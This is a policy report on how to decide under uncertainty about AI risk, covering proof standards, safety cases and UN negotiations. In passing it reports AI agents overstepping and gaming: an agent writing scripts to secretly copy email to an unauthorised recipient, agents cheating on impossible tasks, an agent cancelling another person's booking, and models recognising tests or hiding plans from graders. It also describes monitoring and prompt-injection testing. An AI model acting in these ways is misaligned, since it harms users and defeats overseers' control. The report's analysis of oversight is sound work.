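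A revision could consider an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects, but isn't certain, that this was a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. If so, a safety measure helped cause the behaviour, which would be stronger evidence for the Panel's concern about training than anything the investigators could examine at OpenAI in August.

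## How much evidence is enough, and who must supply it

The Panel published its account of the attack on Hugging Face about ten weeks after it happened. Governments often have to decide sooner and with less evidence. How much evidence they should require depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do and on who has to produce the evidence.

### The evidence dilemma

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to decide. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.), as quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2026), warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm.

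The safety report's version is more useful, because the Panel's wording can sound like an argument for always acting now. A government that wrote detailed rules for chatbots in 2023, for example, might have required tests of a model's answers but ignored which networks it could reach. Those rules would have done little about the agents of 2026, and officials would have had to spend time replacing the rules.

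The problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what it will do, but by the time people know, they depend on it too much to change it easily.

Some evidence, however, arrives much faster than the rest. A model can attempt to break into a simulated network in a day, whereas a trial with human volunteers takes months, and statistics on real harm can take years. A government can therefore ease the dilemma by paying for the quick tests in advance and taking temporary measures while it waits for the slower evidence.

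### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is too weak to settle a question, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. In most civil cases in English and American courts, the person who sues has the burden and must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In criminal cases, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

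The same evidence can lead to opposite outcomes, depending on who must supply the proof. Suppose the best available estimate gives an AI system an 8.6% chance of being dangerous, and the law sets the standard of proof at 95%. If a public body must show that the system is dangerous, it falls far short, and the company can release the system. If the company must show that the system is safe, it can show only a 91.4% chance of safety, so it cannot release the system.

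A better test might cut the chance of danger to 2.2%. The company could then show a 97.8% chance of safety, which would meet the standard. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is therefore not a ban, although it can become one if no available test can meet the standard.

The burden of proof matters much less when the standard of proof is low. If each side only had to show that its claim was more likely than not, the company would win in all these cases. A politician's promise to make developers prove that their models are safe means little until the law sets that standard.

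The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. If a public body has to prove danger, a company can gain by not running a test, since a bad result might help the public body's case. A missing test counts against the company if it has to prove safety instead. This is a strong reason to put the burden on AI developers, who have the training records and the unreleased models. The main drawback is that large companies can afford the paperwork much more easily than small ones.

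### How medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants get approval

In three older industries, the company that wants to sell or operate something dangerous has to supply most of the evidence.

| | Who must show what | Standard | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (United States) | The company shows that a drug is safe and works for a stated use | Substantial evidence from well-controlled trials, with benefits that outweigh the risks | Reports of side effects; the regulator can change the label or withdraw approval |
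| Large aircraft (United States) | The manufacturer shows that the design meets detailed rules | Any failure that would cause a catastrophe must be extremely improbable, about one in a billion flight hours | Fault reports; the regulator can order repairs or ground the fleet |
| Nuclear plants (United Kingdom) | The operator presents a safety case | Risk as low as reasonably practicable, within numerical targets | Inspections and a full review about every ten years |
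| Frontier AI models (most countries) | The developer decides what to show | The developer's own thresholds | Varies; often voluntary reporting |

American drug law shows how much it matters whether a product can be sold by default. Under a 1938 act, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within 60 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, affecting around 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, and had to show that it worked as well as that it was safe.

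Drug regulators weigh a drug's harms against its benefits. They approve cancer treatments with severe side effects because the alternative is worse, but they would reject a headache pill with the same side effects. AI has no standard this clear, partly because a general-purpose model has no single use to weigh the risks against.

Test flights alone could not show that an aircraft meets the standard. By the formula for clean records given earlier, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Engineers instead work out how each part can fail, how often it does, and what backs it up. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes the same point about engines. Aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. Much of the evidence on AI is still that a model didn't fail when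 tested, since nobody can yet list the ways a large model may fail.

Putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer also has a weakness, because somebody else still needs to question the manufacturer's assumptions. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's employees, and Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in a new flight-control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

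The British nuclear rule requires operators to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators treat an accident risk to a member of the public above about 1 in 10,000 a year as generally unacceptable, and expect little further action once it is below 1 in a million. Nobody has agreed on equivalent numbers for AI, or on a way to measure whether a model meets them.

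### The case for precaution and the case against it

Supporters of precaution argue that governments should sometimes restrict a technology before they have proof of harm. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by campaigners and scientists, sets out a stronger version that puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead with an activity.

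The best argument for precaution is the record of warnings that governments ignored. British factory inspectors reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. The decision to wait for better evidence mostly harmed people other than those who made it, and people who inhaled the dust decades ago are still dying.

Waiting may be even riskier with AI, because asbestos at least did not become more capable while people studied it.

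The case against precaution starts with the benefits lost to delay. If an AI system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, holding it back for six months would lead to about 500 more deaths. Those deaths would get little public attention because nobody could identify the victims. Economists have made the same argument about drug approval. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law, and he argued that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that many of the missing drugs might not have worked, and that the number of new drugs had also fallen in other countries.

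In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of precaution contradicts itself because every option carries risks. For example, using AI in hospitals and keeping it out could both be dangerous, so a rule that forbids every risky choice would forbid both. He is right about the strong version, but his argument doesn't apply to the modest Rio version, which says only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing.

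Critics also say that speculative harms can justify any restriction. For example, someone could claim that a translation app has a one in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss would be eight lives, which sounds like enough to ban the app, even though the probability was made up.

But benefits are just as easy to make up as harms. The translation app might also have a one in a billion chance of helping a scientist save all 8 billion people, and the two claims cancel out. Someone who wants a restriction should therefore describe how the harm would happen, in enough detail for investigators to look for the steps. Nobody can do this for the app, but investigators have already found several of the steps for agents that break into other companies' computers.

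Precaution also includes much milder measures than a ban. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes two measures that imposed very different burdens. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", and its tighter security standards significantly delayed research. It also expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A critic who thinks a pause is too burdensome may still have no good argument against the monitoring.

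### A simple rule for deciding when to act

Let C be the cost of a measure, including any benefits it delays, and let L be the loss it would avert. If the loss has probability *p*, the measure saves *p* × L on average, so it is worth taking when *p* × L is greater than C, that is, when *p* is greater than C/L. The American judge Learned Hand used much the same formula in 1947 to decide whether the owner of a runaway barge had been negligent.

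Suppose three states are considering whether to ban a new AI agent from their government and hospital networks for a year. They agree that a dangerous agent would cost each of them $100 billion, and that the ban would prevent this loss. But the ban would cost them different amounts. State X can easily use another product, state Y has several companies that depend on the agent, and state Z is home to the agent's developer and is very short of doctors.

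The agent has passed a safety test. Its chance of being dangerous is 2.2% if dangerous systems can't recognise the test and 8.6% if most of them can, as worked out in the section on test results. All these numbers are invented.

| State | Cost of the ban (C) | Threshold (C/L) | Decision at 2.2% | Decision at 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1 billion | 1% | Ban | Ban |
| Y | $5 billion | 5% | Allow | Ban |
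| Z | $20 billion | 20% | Allow | Allow |

The three governments can fully accept the same scientific report and still act differently, without any of them being ignorant or dishonest. If X accuses Z of ignoring the science, X is wrong, because at 8.6% the ban would cost Z $20 billion and save it only $8.6 billion on average.

Learning whether the agent could recognise the test changes only Y's decision. A diplomat trying to persuade Z would do better to find a cheaper measure than to commission another study. If strict monitoring cost Z $5 billion and prevented the same loss, Z's threshold would fall to 5%, so Z would act at 8.6%.

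The burden of a precaution also depends on what rivals do. OpenAI argues, in a proposal by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, that common standards would let companies keep developing models without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage. The argument serves OpenAI's interests, but it is sound, because a developer loses less by pausing if its competitors also pause. An agreement can therefore make a measure worthwhile that no company or state would take alone.

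The rule also has to allow for measures that only partly work. If the ban would avert half the loss, L is $50 billion instead of $100 billion, and every threshold doubles. State Y would then need a 10% chance of danger to act, so 8.6% would no longer be enough. Two experts who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the ban if one thinks staff will get round it.

### Where the rule strains

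The rule requires a probability, and experts don't agree on one for AI. The 8.6% figure depends on the assumption that 100 in every 1,000 AI systems are dangerous before any test. If the true number is 10 in 1,000, the same test result leaves about a 0.85% chance that the system is dangerous, and none of the three states should act. If it is 300 in 1,000, the chance is about 27%, and all three should act. Nobody knows the true number, so the calculated chance can seem more reliable than it is.

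Even so, the calculation can show which disagreements matter. A government can run it with the lowest and highest probabilities that serious experts defend. If the two results lead to different decisions, the government knows what to spend its research money on; otherwise, it doesn't need to settle the experts' disagreement.

Irreversible losses are a more serious difficulty. The rule works on averages, which suits a state that makes many similar decisions and can recover from the bad ones, but not a state that could lose everything in one decision and have no later ones to make up for it.

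The worst losses are also hard to value. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of roughly $100 quadrillion, and a measure that costs $20 billion would be worth taking if the probability of that loss were about one in 5 million. No test can distinguish a probability of one in 5 million from one in 50 million, so when the rule is applied to human extinction, whoever chooses the probability effectively makes the decision.

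The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and better information is on the way, keeping options open has a value that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. For example, this usually favours delaying the release of a model's weights, because the developer can't recall them. But a restriction can be hard to reverse too. A law may create an agency with a budget to defend, and a country that stops training models may lose engineers who don't come back. A measure that expires unless the government renews it avoids some of this problem.

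### What a safety case contains

A regulator that puts the burden on a developer also has to tell it what form the proof should take. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and other industries later adopted them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It normally has these parts:

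- **Top claim:** what the author says is safe, where, and for how long.
- **Sub-claims:** statements that together would make the top claim true.
- **Evidence:** the tests, records and witnesses that support each sub-claim.
- **Assumptions:** conditions that the argument takes for granted.
- **Withdrawal conditions:** events after which the claim no longer holds.

A safety case differs from a set of test results because it has to explain why the results matter. A good score on a medical exam doesn't show that an agent is safe in a hospital. The author must argue that the exam resembles hospital work, and readers can then challenge that argument.

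*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It covers the companies that make frontier models but not those that build products on top of them. This is a gap, because most patients, travellers and taxpayers will encounter models through those products.

### A safety case for an agent in a hospital

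Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to book appointments and draft discharge letters, which tell patients and their family doctors what treatment to continue at home. The agent needs an account on the hospital's network. The top claim might be that this version of the agent can do both jobs at this hospital for the next six months without causing more serious harm to patients than the current process does.

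| Sub-claim | Test, record or witness | Who should provide it | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does the work accurately | Drafts for 3,000 past patients, which doctors compare with the full records | The hospital, with an outside statistician | Serious errors exceed the agreed rate |
| It can't reach drug orders, medical devices or the open internet | The list of account permissions; an attempted break-out by people and a strong AI agent | The hospital's network staff; an outside security firm | Anyone finds an unexplained connection |
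| It doesn't break rules to finish a task | Tasks with no permitted solution, such as booking a patient into a full clinic; the developer's training and incident records | A third-party evaluator with access to those records | The same model hides or fakes its actions anywhere |
| It ignores instructions hidden in incoming documents | Test referral letters with planted commands | The third-party evaluator | A planted command succeeds |
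| Staff notice its mistakes and can manage without it | Deliberate errors in some drafts; an unannounced shutdown; interviews with nurses and night staff | The hospital, with the health regulator watching | Staff miss too many errors or can't restore the manual process |

No single organisation can fill in this table, because the developer doesn't know how busy the wards are at night and the hospital has never seen the training records. The evaluator needs deeper access than a customer gets, as the section on how outsiders obtain evidence explains.

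The full-clinic test is based on how agents have already behaved. Agents at OpenAI began to cheat when they faced impossible tasks, and the agent in the Pilates story cancelled somebody else's booking. A hospital agent that cancelled a stranger's scan to make room for its own patient would still get a good score.

The sub-claims work together. If doctors find no serious error in 3,000 drafts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean up to 20 serious errors in 20,000 letters over six months. If staff catch 90% of them, up to two reach patients. But staff who have read hundreds of good drafts may stop reading carefully, and if they catch only half, up to ten reach patients. The hospital should therefore plant its deliberate errors in the fifth month as well as in the first week.

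Whether two errors are acceptable depends on how many serious errors doctors make in the letters they write themselves. Many hospitals would have to measure that first. Without that figure, nobody can support the top claim, however well the agent performs.

The case also depends on the model, the network and the number of staff staying roughly the same. If the developer updates the model in the third month, the network permissions are still sound, but the results on accuracy and rule-breaking came from the old version. Until the evaluator repeats the tests, the hospital could stay on the old version or let the agent draft letters but not book anything.

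An organization that buys an AI model, such as a hospital, can't simply rely on the developer's own safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial in which a product maker tried to build on a safety case from Google DeepMind. The case was supposed to show that the model was unable to cause a certain harm, but it implicitly relied on Google DeepMind's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model. The paper recommends that developers supply a safety case written for customers, as component makers already do for cars and railways.

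### OpenAI's proposal and the work of the British institute

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases. The company called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

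The documents would cover three layers of protection: training the model to behave, containing it, and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should store agents' records where nobody can alter them and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. They should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its plans. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how people use the finished model.

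The fullest account of the review process is 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. According to 卜, someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem might invalidate the case.

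These rules could have changed what happened in July. Under the proposal, a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. That wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff responded to an alert and advised that the test could continue. A written case might have helped if it had listed forbidden internet access in advance as a reason to stop.

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. It also said that models should be trained without live internet access. Outsiders can't tell how good the safety cases are unless they can read them.

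Altman and Brockman later proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores, and outsiders can't verify the figures the company has published. So far, the proposal has no agreed standard of proof and doesn't say who would judge the evidence or enforce the thresholds.

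The UK's AI Security Institute has worked on safety cases since 2024 and has published outlines that developers can adapt. One sets out the argument that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. That argument was plausible for 2024 models, but it can't work for a model that has broken into the institute's hardest simulated network on every attempt.

Another outline, published in 2025, assumes that the model may try to do harm and argues that the controls would stop it. Testers build a version of the model that tries to steal data, and the developer measures how often the controls catch it. The developer must then show that the testers tried hard enough and that the controls work as well in real use. Developers of capable models will probably have to rely on this kind of argument. They could instead argue that a model is safe in every setting because it is aligned, but *Understanding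 as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reports no known case that does this.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They say most AI safety cases ask only whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas engineers start a safety case with the first design and keep it up to date until they scrap the machine. They also found that the institute's cyber outline cites test results for one claim without explaining why the results support it. By their standard, OpenAI's focus on training is an improvement, although a case that stops before release leaves out what happens afterward.

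### The Nimrod review and the need for a challenger

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod less than two years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who worked on it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left open more than 40% of the hazards it had identified, and gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. Haddon-Cave considered the case the best chance to find the fault before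 the fire.

Critics of safety cases think this was more than bad luck, because someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and will tend to find some. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument in 2011 and recommended that analysts try to show a system is unsafe. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a similar worry about AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

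Like the Nimrod team, AI developers face the temptation to assume that a product is safe because it has never done anything terrible, and their record is much shorter. The assumption comes naturally when a product is popular, and a company that has spent billions on a training run very much wants its safety case to succeed.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case was a bad one, and that the remedy is an independent challenger who tries to break the argument. But the Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the technology company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. A challenger in name only may be worse than none, because everyone else becomes less careful.

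OpenAI's dissenting report is a good idea, but its author works for the same company as the team under review. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't judge who is right about the dismissals, but an employee who has to write a harsh dissent will think about them either way.

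The outside evaluators who signed agreements with OpenAI in November are closer to what the defenders have in mind. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. But unlike OpenAI's senior leaders, the evaluators can't veto a run.

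In the hospital example, the health regulator could choose the challenger and charge the developer for the work, so that the challenger wouldn't depend on the developer or the hospital for its next contract. The regulator could also plant ten mistakes in the safety case before handing it over, to check that the challenger reads the documents. If the challenger reports only two of them, the regulator should find another challenger before the agent gets its account.

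## Why many states find it hard to agree that AI is dangerous

At the UN, a single sentence about the danger of AI may need the consent of 193 governments, some of which are at war with each other, whereas a hospital regulator can read a safety case and decide alone. These governments have agreed on several texts about AI since 2024, but in November 2026 they split 79 to 57 over a resolution meant to support the UN's own scientific panel, and very little of the dispute was about whether AI is dangerous.

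### How states adopt a text

A text passes by consensus if no participant formally objects, so its passage often reflects tolerance more than agreement. A state that dislikes the text can stay silent, or criticize it in a speech after it passes.

In a General Assembly vote, only the yes and no votes count towards the majority, so abstaining has the same effect on the result as being absent. This makes it fairly easy to pass a resolution that most states haven't supported.

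A permanent member of the Security Council can stop a resolution by voting no, but by long practice its abstention doesn't. Statements issued in the name of the Council's president need the consent of all 15 members, so a country serving a two-year term can block one as easily as the United States or China.

In line-by-line approval, delegates must reach consensus on each sentence. They view it on a screen, argue about the wording, and move on when the objections stop. The Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) adds another condition in its working draft, *Rolling text* (2025): "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state that is happy with nine paragraphs can therefore block them all to get its way on the tenth.

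### A toy calculation

Suppose each state independently accepts a given sentence with probability 99%. The probability that all 15 members of the Security Council accept it is 0.99¹⁵, or 86%. For all 193 UN members, it is 0.99¹⁹³, or 14%. For all 193 to have even odds of agreeing, each state would have to object to fewer than one sentence in 278.

Longer texts are much harder to agree on. If the Council has to agree on ten sentences, and each carries a separate risk of objection, the probability of agreement falls to 22%. Under majority voting, a few objections wouldn't block the text.

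States do not decide independently, though. The 27 members of the EU usually agree on a position and have one country read it out, and the Group of 77 does much the same for over 130 developing countries. If the 193 UN members acted as 20 independent blocs, the chance of unanimity would rise from 14% to 82%. Small states also tend to drop an objection when they find that no other state shares it.

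Diplomats can also reword the sentence after each failure and try again. If each new version has an independent 14% chance of success, they have a 79% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Late-night negotiations roughly follow this pattern, which works well when objections are more or less accidental.

Rewording doesn't help when a state wants no text at all. If one government out of 193 rejects every version, consensus is impossible, even if the other 192 would accept any of them. That state can also demand concessions in return for giving way, since it knows the others need its agreement. One determined objector is therefore a bigger obstacle to consensus than the number of states involved.

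### The record since 2023

| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| March 2024 | General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, led by the United States | Adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, led by China | Adopted without a vote |
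| November 2024 | First Committee draft on military AI | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstentions |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 signatories; the United States and the UK refused |
| August 2025 | Resolution creating the Panel and the Global Dialogue | Adopted without a vote |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Nearly 90 signatories, including the United States and China |
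| July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | No vote; a summary by the co-chairs |
| 21 November 2026 | Conference on autonomous weapons | Consensus on two more years of work; legal force undecided |
| 24 November 2026 | Second Committee vote on Russia's draft about the Panel and the Dialogue | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions (Russian reports: 42) |

In 2024, states easily agreed on two UN resolutions that dealt with civilian AI and were non-binding. eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that more than 120 countries co-sponsored the American resolution. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that the United States supported the Chinese one a few months later.

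At the Paris summit, the United States and the UK both refused to sign the summit's statement, but for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. Britain wanted the statement to do more on both, so its refusal was not a judgement that AI is safe.

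When the General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025, the Danish representative, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus and said it "sends a strong signal to the world", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States could easily have broken that consensus by demanding a recorded vote, but it didn't. In the same meeting, it did demand one on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and lost 114 to 1.

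The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the AI panel's 40 members, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Few states opposed the appointments, but 72 of the 193 member states cast no vote. Their reasons are hard to determine, because a state might not vote out of quiet disapproval or because its mission is too small to attend several meetings at once.

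The American delegation signed the New Delhi declaration little more than a week after voting against the Panel. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI through voluntary measures, and the delegation's leader rejected global governance of AI altogether in his summit speech. The United States was evidently willing to sign the same text as China, as long as that text gave no international body a role the United States disliked.

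Governments didn't have to agree on anything at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. The second will be harder. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, its co-chairs have to consult governments and "agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the UN's review of its digital compact.

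### The autonomous weapons talks

The weapons negotiators in Geneva have been seeking consensus on AI the longest. In 2021 their mandate was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 it changed to formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). By December 2025 they had a draft definition of an autonomous weapon, but its opening words were still in brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they haven't agreed on.

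The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to decide what to do with it. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

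The meeting ended before dawn on 21 November, after a night of argument over a few words. Diplomats said Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026).

News reports gave incompatible accounts of the result of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Russian site 72news.ru wrote that the UN had postponed the discussion of AI weapons until 2028, while Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reported that the talks had collapsed. The officials in charge described an outcome between the two. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that states had a mandate to work out an instrument within two years, and that a binding one "is still open; it's not closed",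 according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, said that governments will decide at the end whether the text is binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

The states postponed the decision about legal force and will keep talking in the meantime. Moving from "possible measures" to "an instrument" is real progress, but it took five years.

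The decision rule explains much of the result. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument in the General Assembly's First Committee a month earlier. They could outvote the objectors in the Assembly, but in Geneva every party has to consent, and they got a weaker mandate.

### The vote on Russia's draft

Three days after the weapons conference, Russia was on the winning side of a vote on its draft, titled "Supporting the functioning" of the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the 13-point draft. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), it affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, and called for wider access for developing countries.

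Brazil, India, China and Mexico voted for the UN committee's AI governance draft, which supported the Panel. The United States, the UK, Canada, Japan and the EU opposed it, so its opponents included many of the Panel's strongest supporters. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence the review of the digital compact before governments had properly discussed it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Canada said its objections were mainly procedural, and the UK pointed to the lack of consensus.

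Reports give either 47 or 42 abstentions, and 47 is the better figure. EconoTimes reports 47, citing the UN's own press release. Sputnik and several other Russian outlets report 42, but they mostly rely on the Russian mission or on state news agencies, so their agreement adds little evidence. The higher figure also fits the turnout better, since it implies that 183 delegations took part, compared with 184 and 183 in two other votes at the meeting, while the lower figure implies 178. There is a small chance that 47 is a copying mistake, because EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions for a vote on trade.

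The vote took place on 24 November, the date the Russian mission gives. EconoTimes dates it to 25 November, but Sputnik published the result while it was still the evening of 24 November in New York.

The 79 yes votes were 58% of the votes that counted but only 41% of the UN's members. If the Assembly treated the matter as an "important question", which requires a two-thirds majority, the same votes would not be enough. Committee approval is only a recommendation to the full Assembly, which was due to consider the draft in December.

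A year earlier, the same committee had passed a text on digital technology and development by 174 votes to 2, with 1 abstention, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). Delegates can agree on texts about technology, but they split over the Russian text, which concerned a process that other governments wanted to keep as it was.

### What governments say they want

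The United States objects to the UN's involvement. Its representative said in February 2026 that, "with sovereignty in mind", it considered the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She added that the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk's *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* (2026). In the Security Council that September, the American speaker again rejected global governance of AI and transferring responsibility to international organisations, according to the Russian site CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*.

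China wants the UN to have the central role, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, has called it "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". CNews reports that at the September meeting the Chinese side called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, and that Fu accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". China made a milder request to the Panel itself, asking its members to make help for developing countries a "core issue".

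Russian diplomats also talk about monopoly. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said the Russian draft appealed to countries that want a digital future "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations". But Russia's ambassador to the UN has said he sees no reason for further limits on military AI, according to 72news.ru.

The EU cares most about keeping the Panel independent. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, said in February that the Panel's scientific excellence and independence would be "essential to its legitimacy". The UK asked the Panel's members to publish their rules for handling evidence and differences of opinion.

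Developing countries mostly ask for a share in the technology and in decisions about it. In 2025 Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the key was "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance". It also warned against mistaking the group's flexibility in the negotiations for a compromise on its priorities. Developing countries don't all vote the same way. Cuba supported Russia's draft in November 2026 and said that developing countries need a meaningful role in making the rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue.

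### How much of this is about facts

None of these objections is a claim that AI is safe. The clearest factual statement that governments have agreed on is probably still the one from Bletchley, where the United States and China both accepted that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". This wording is weak because "potential" covers almost any probability above zero, but neither country has retracted it in the later UN statements described here.

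The American votes on military AI are rough evidence that a state's position can change with its government even when AI has not become less dangerous. In November 2024, the First Committee approved a draft that mentioned the risk of an arms race and of miscalculation, with only North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted yes. A year later, after a change of government, it voted no on a similar resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that it warned of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

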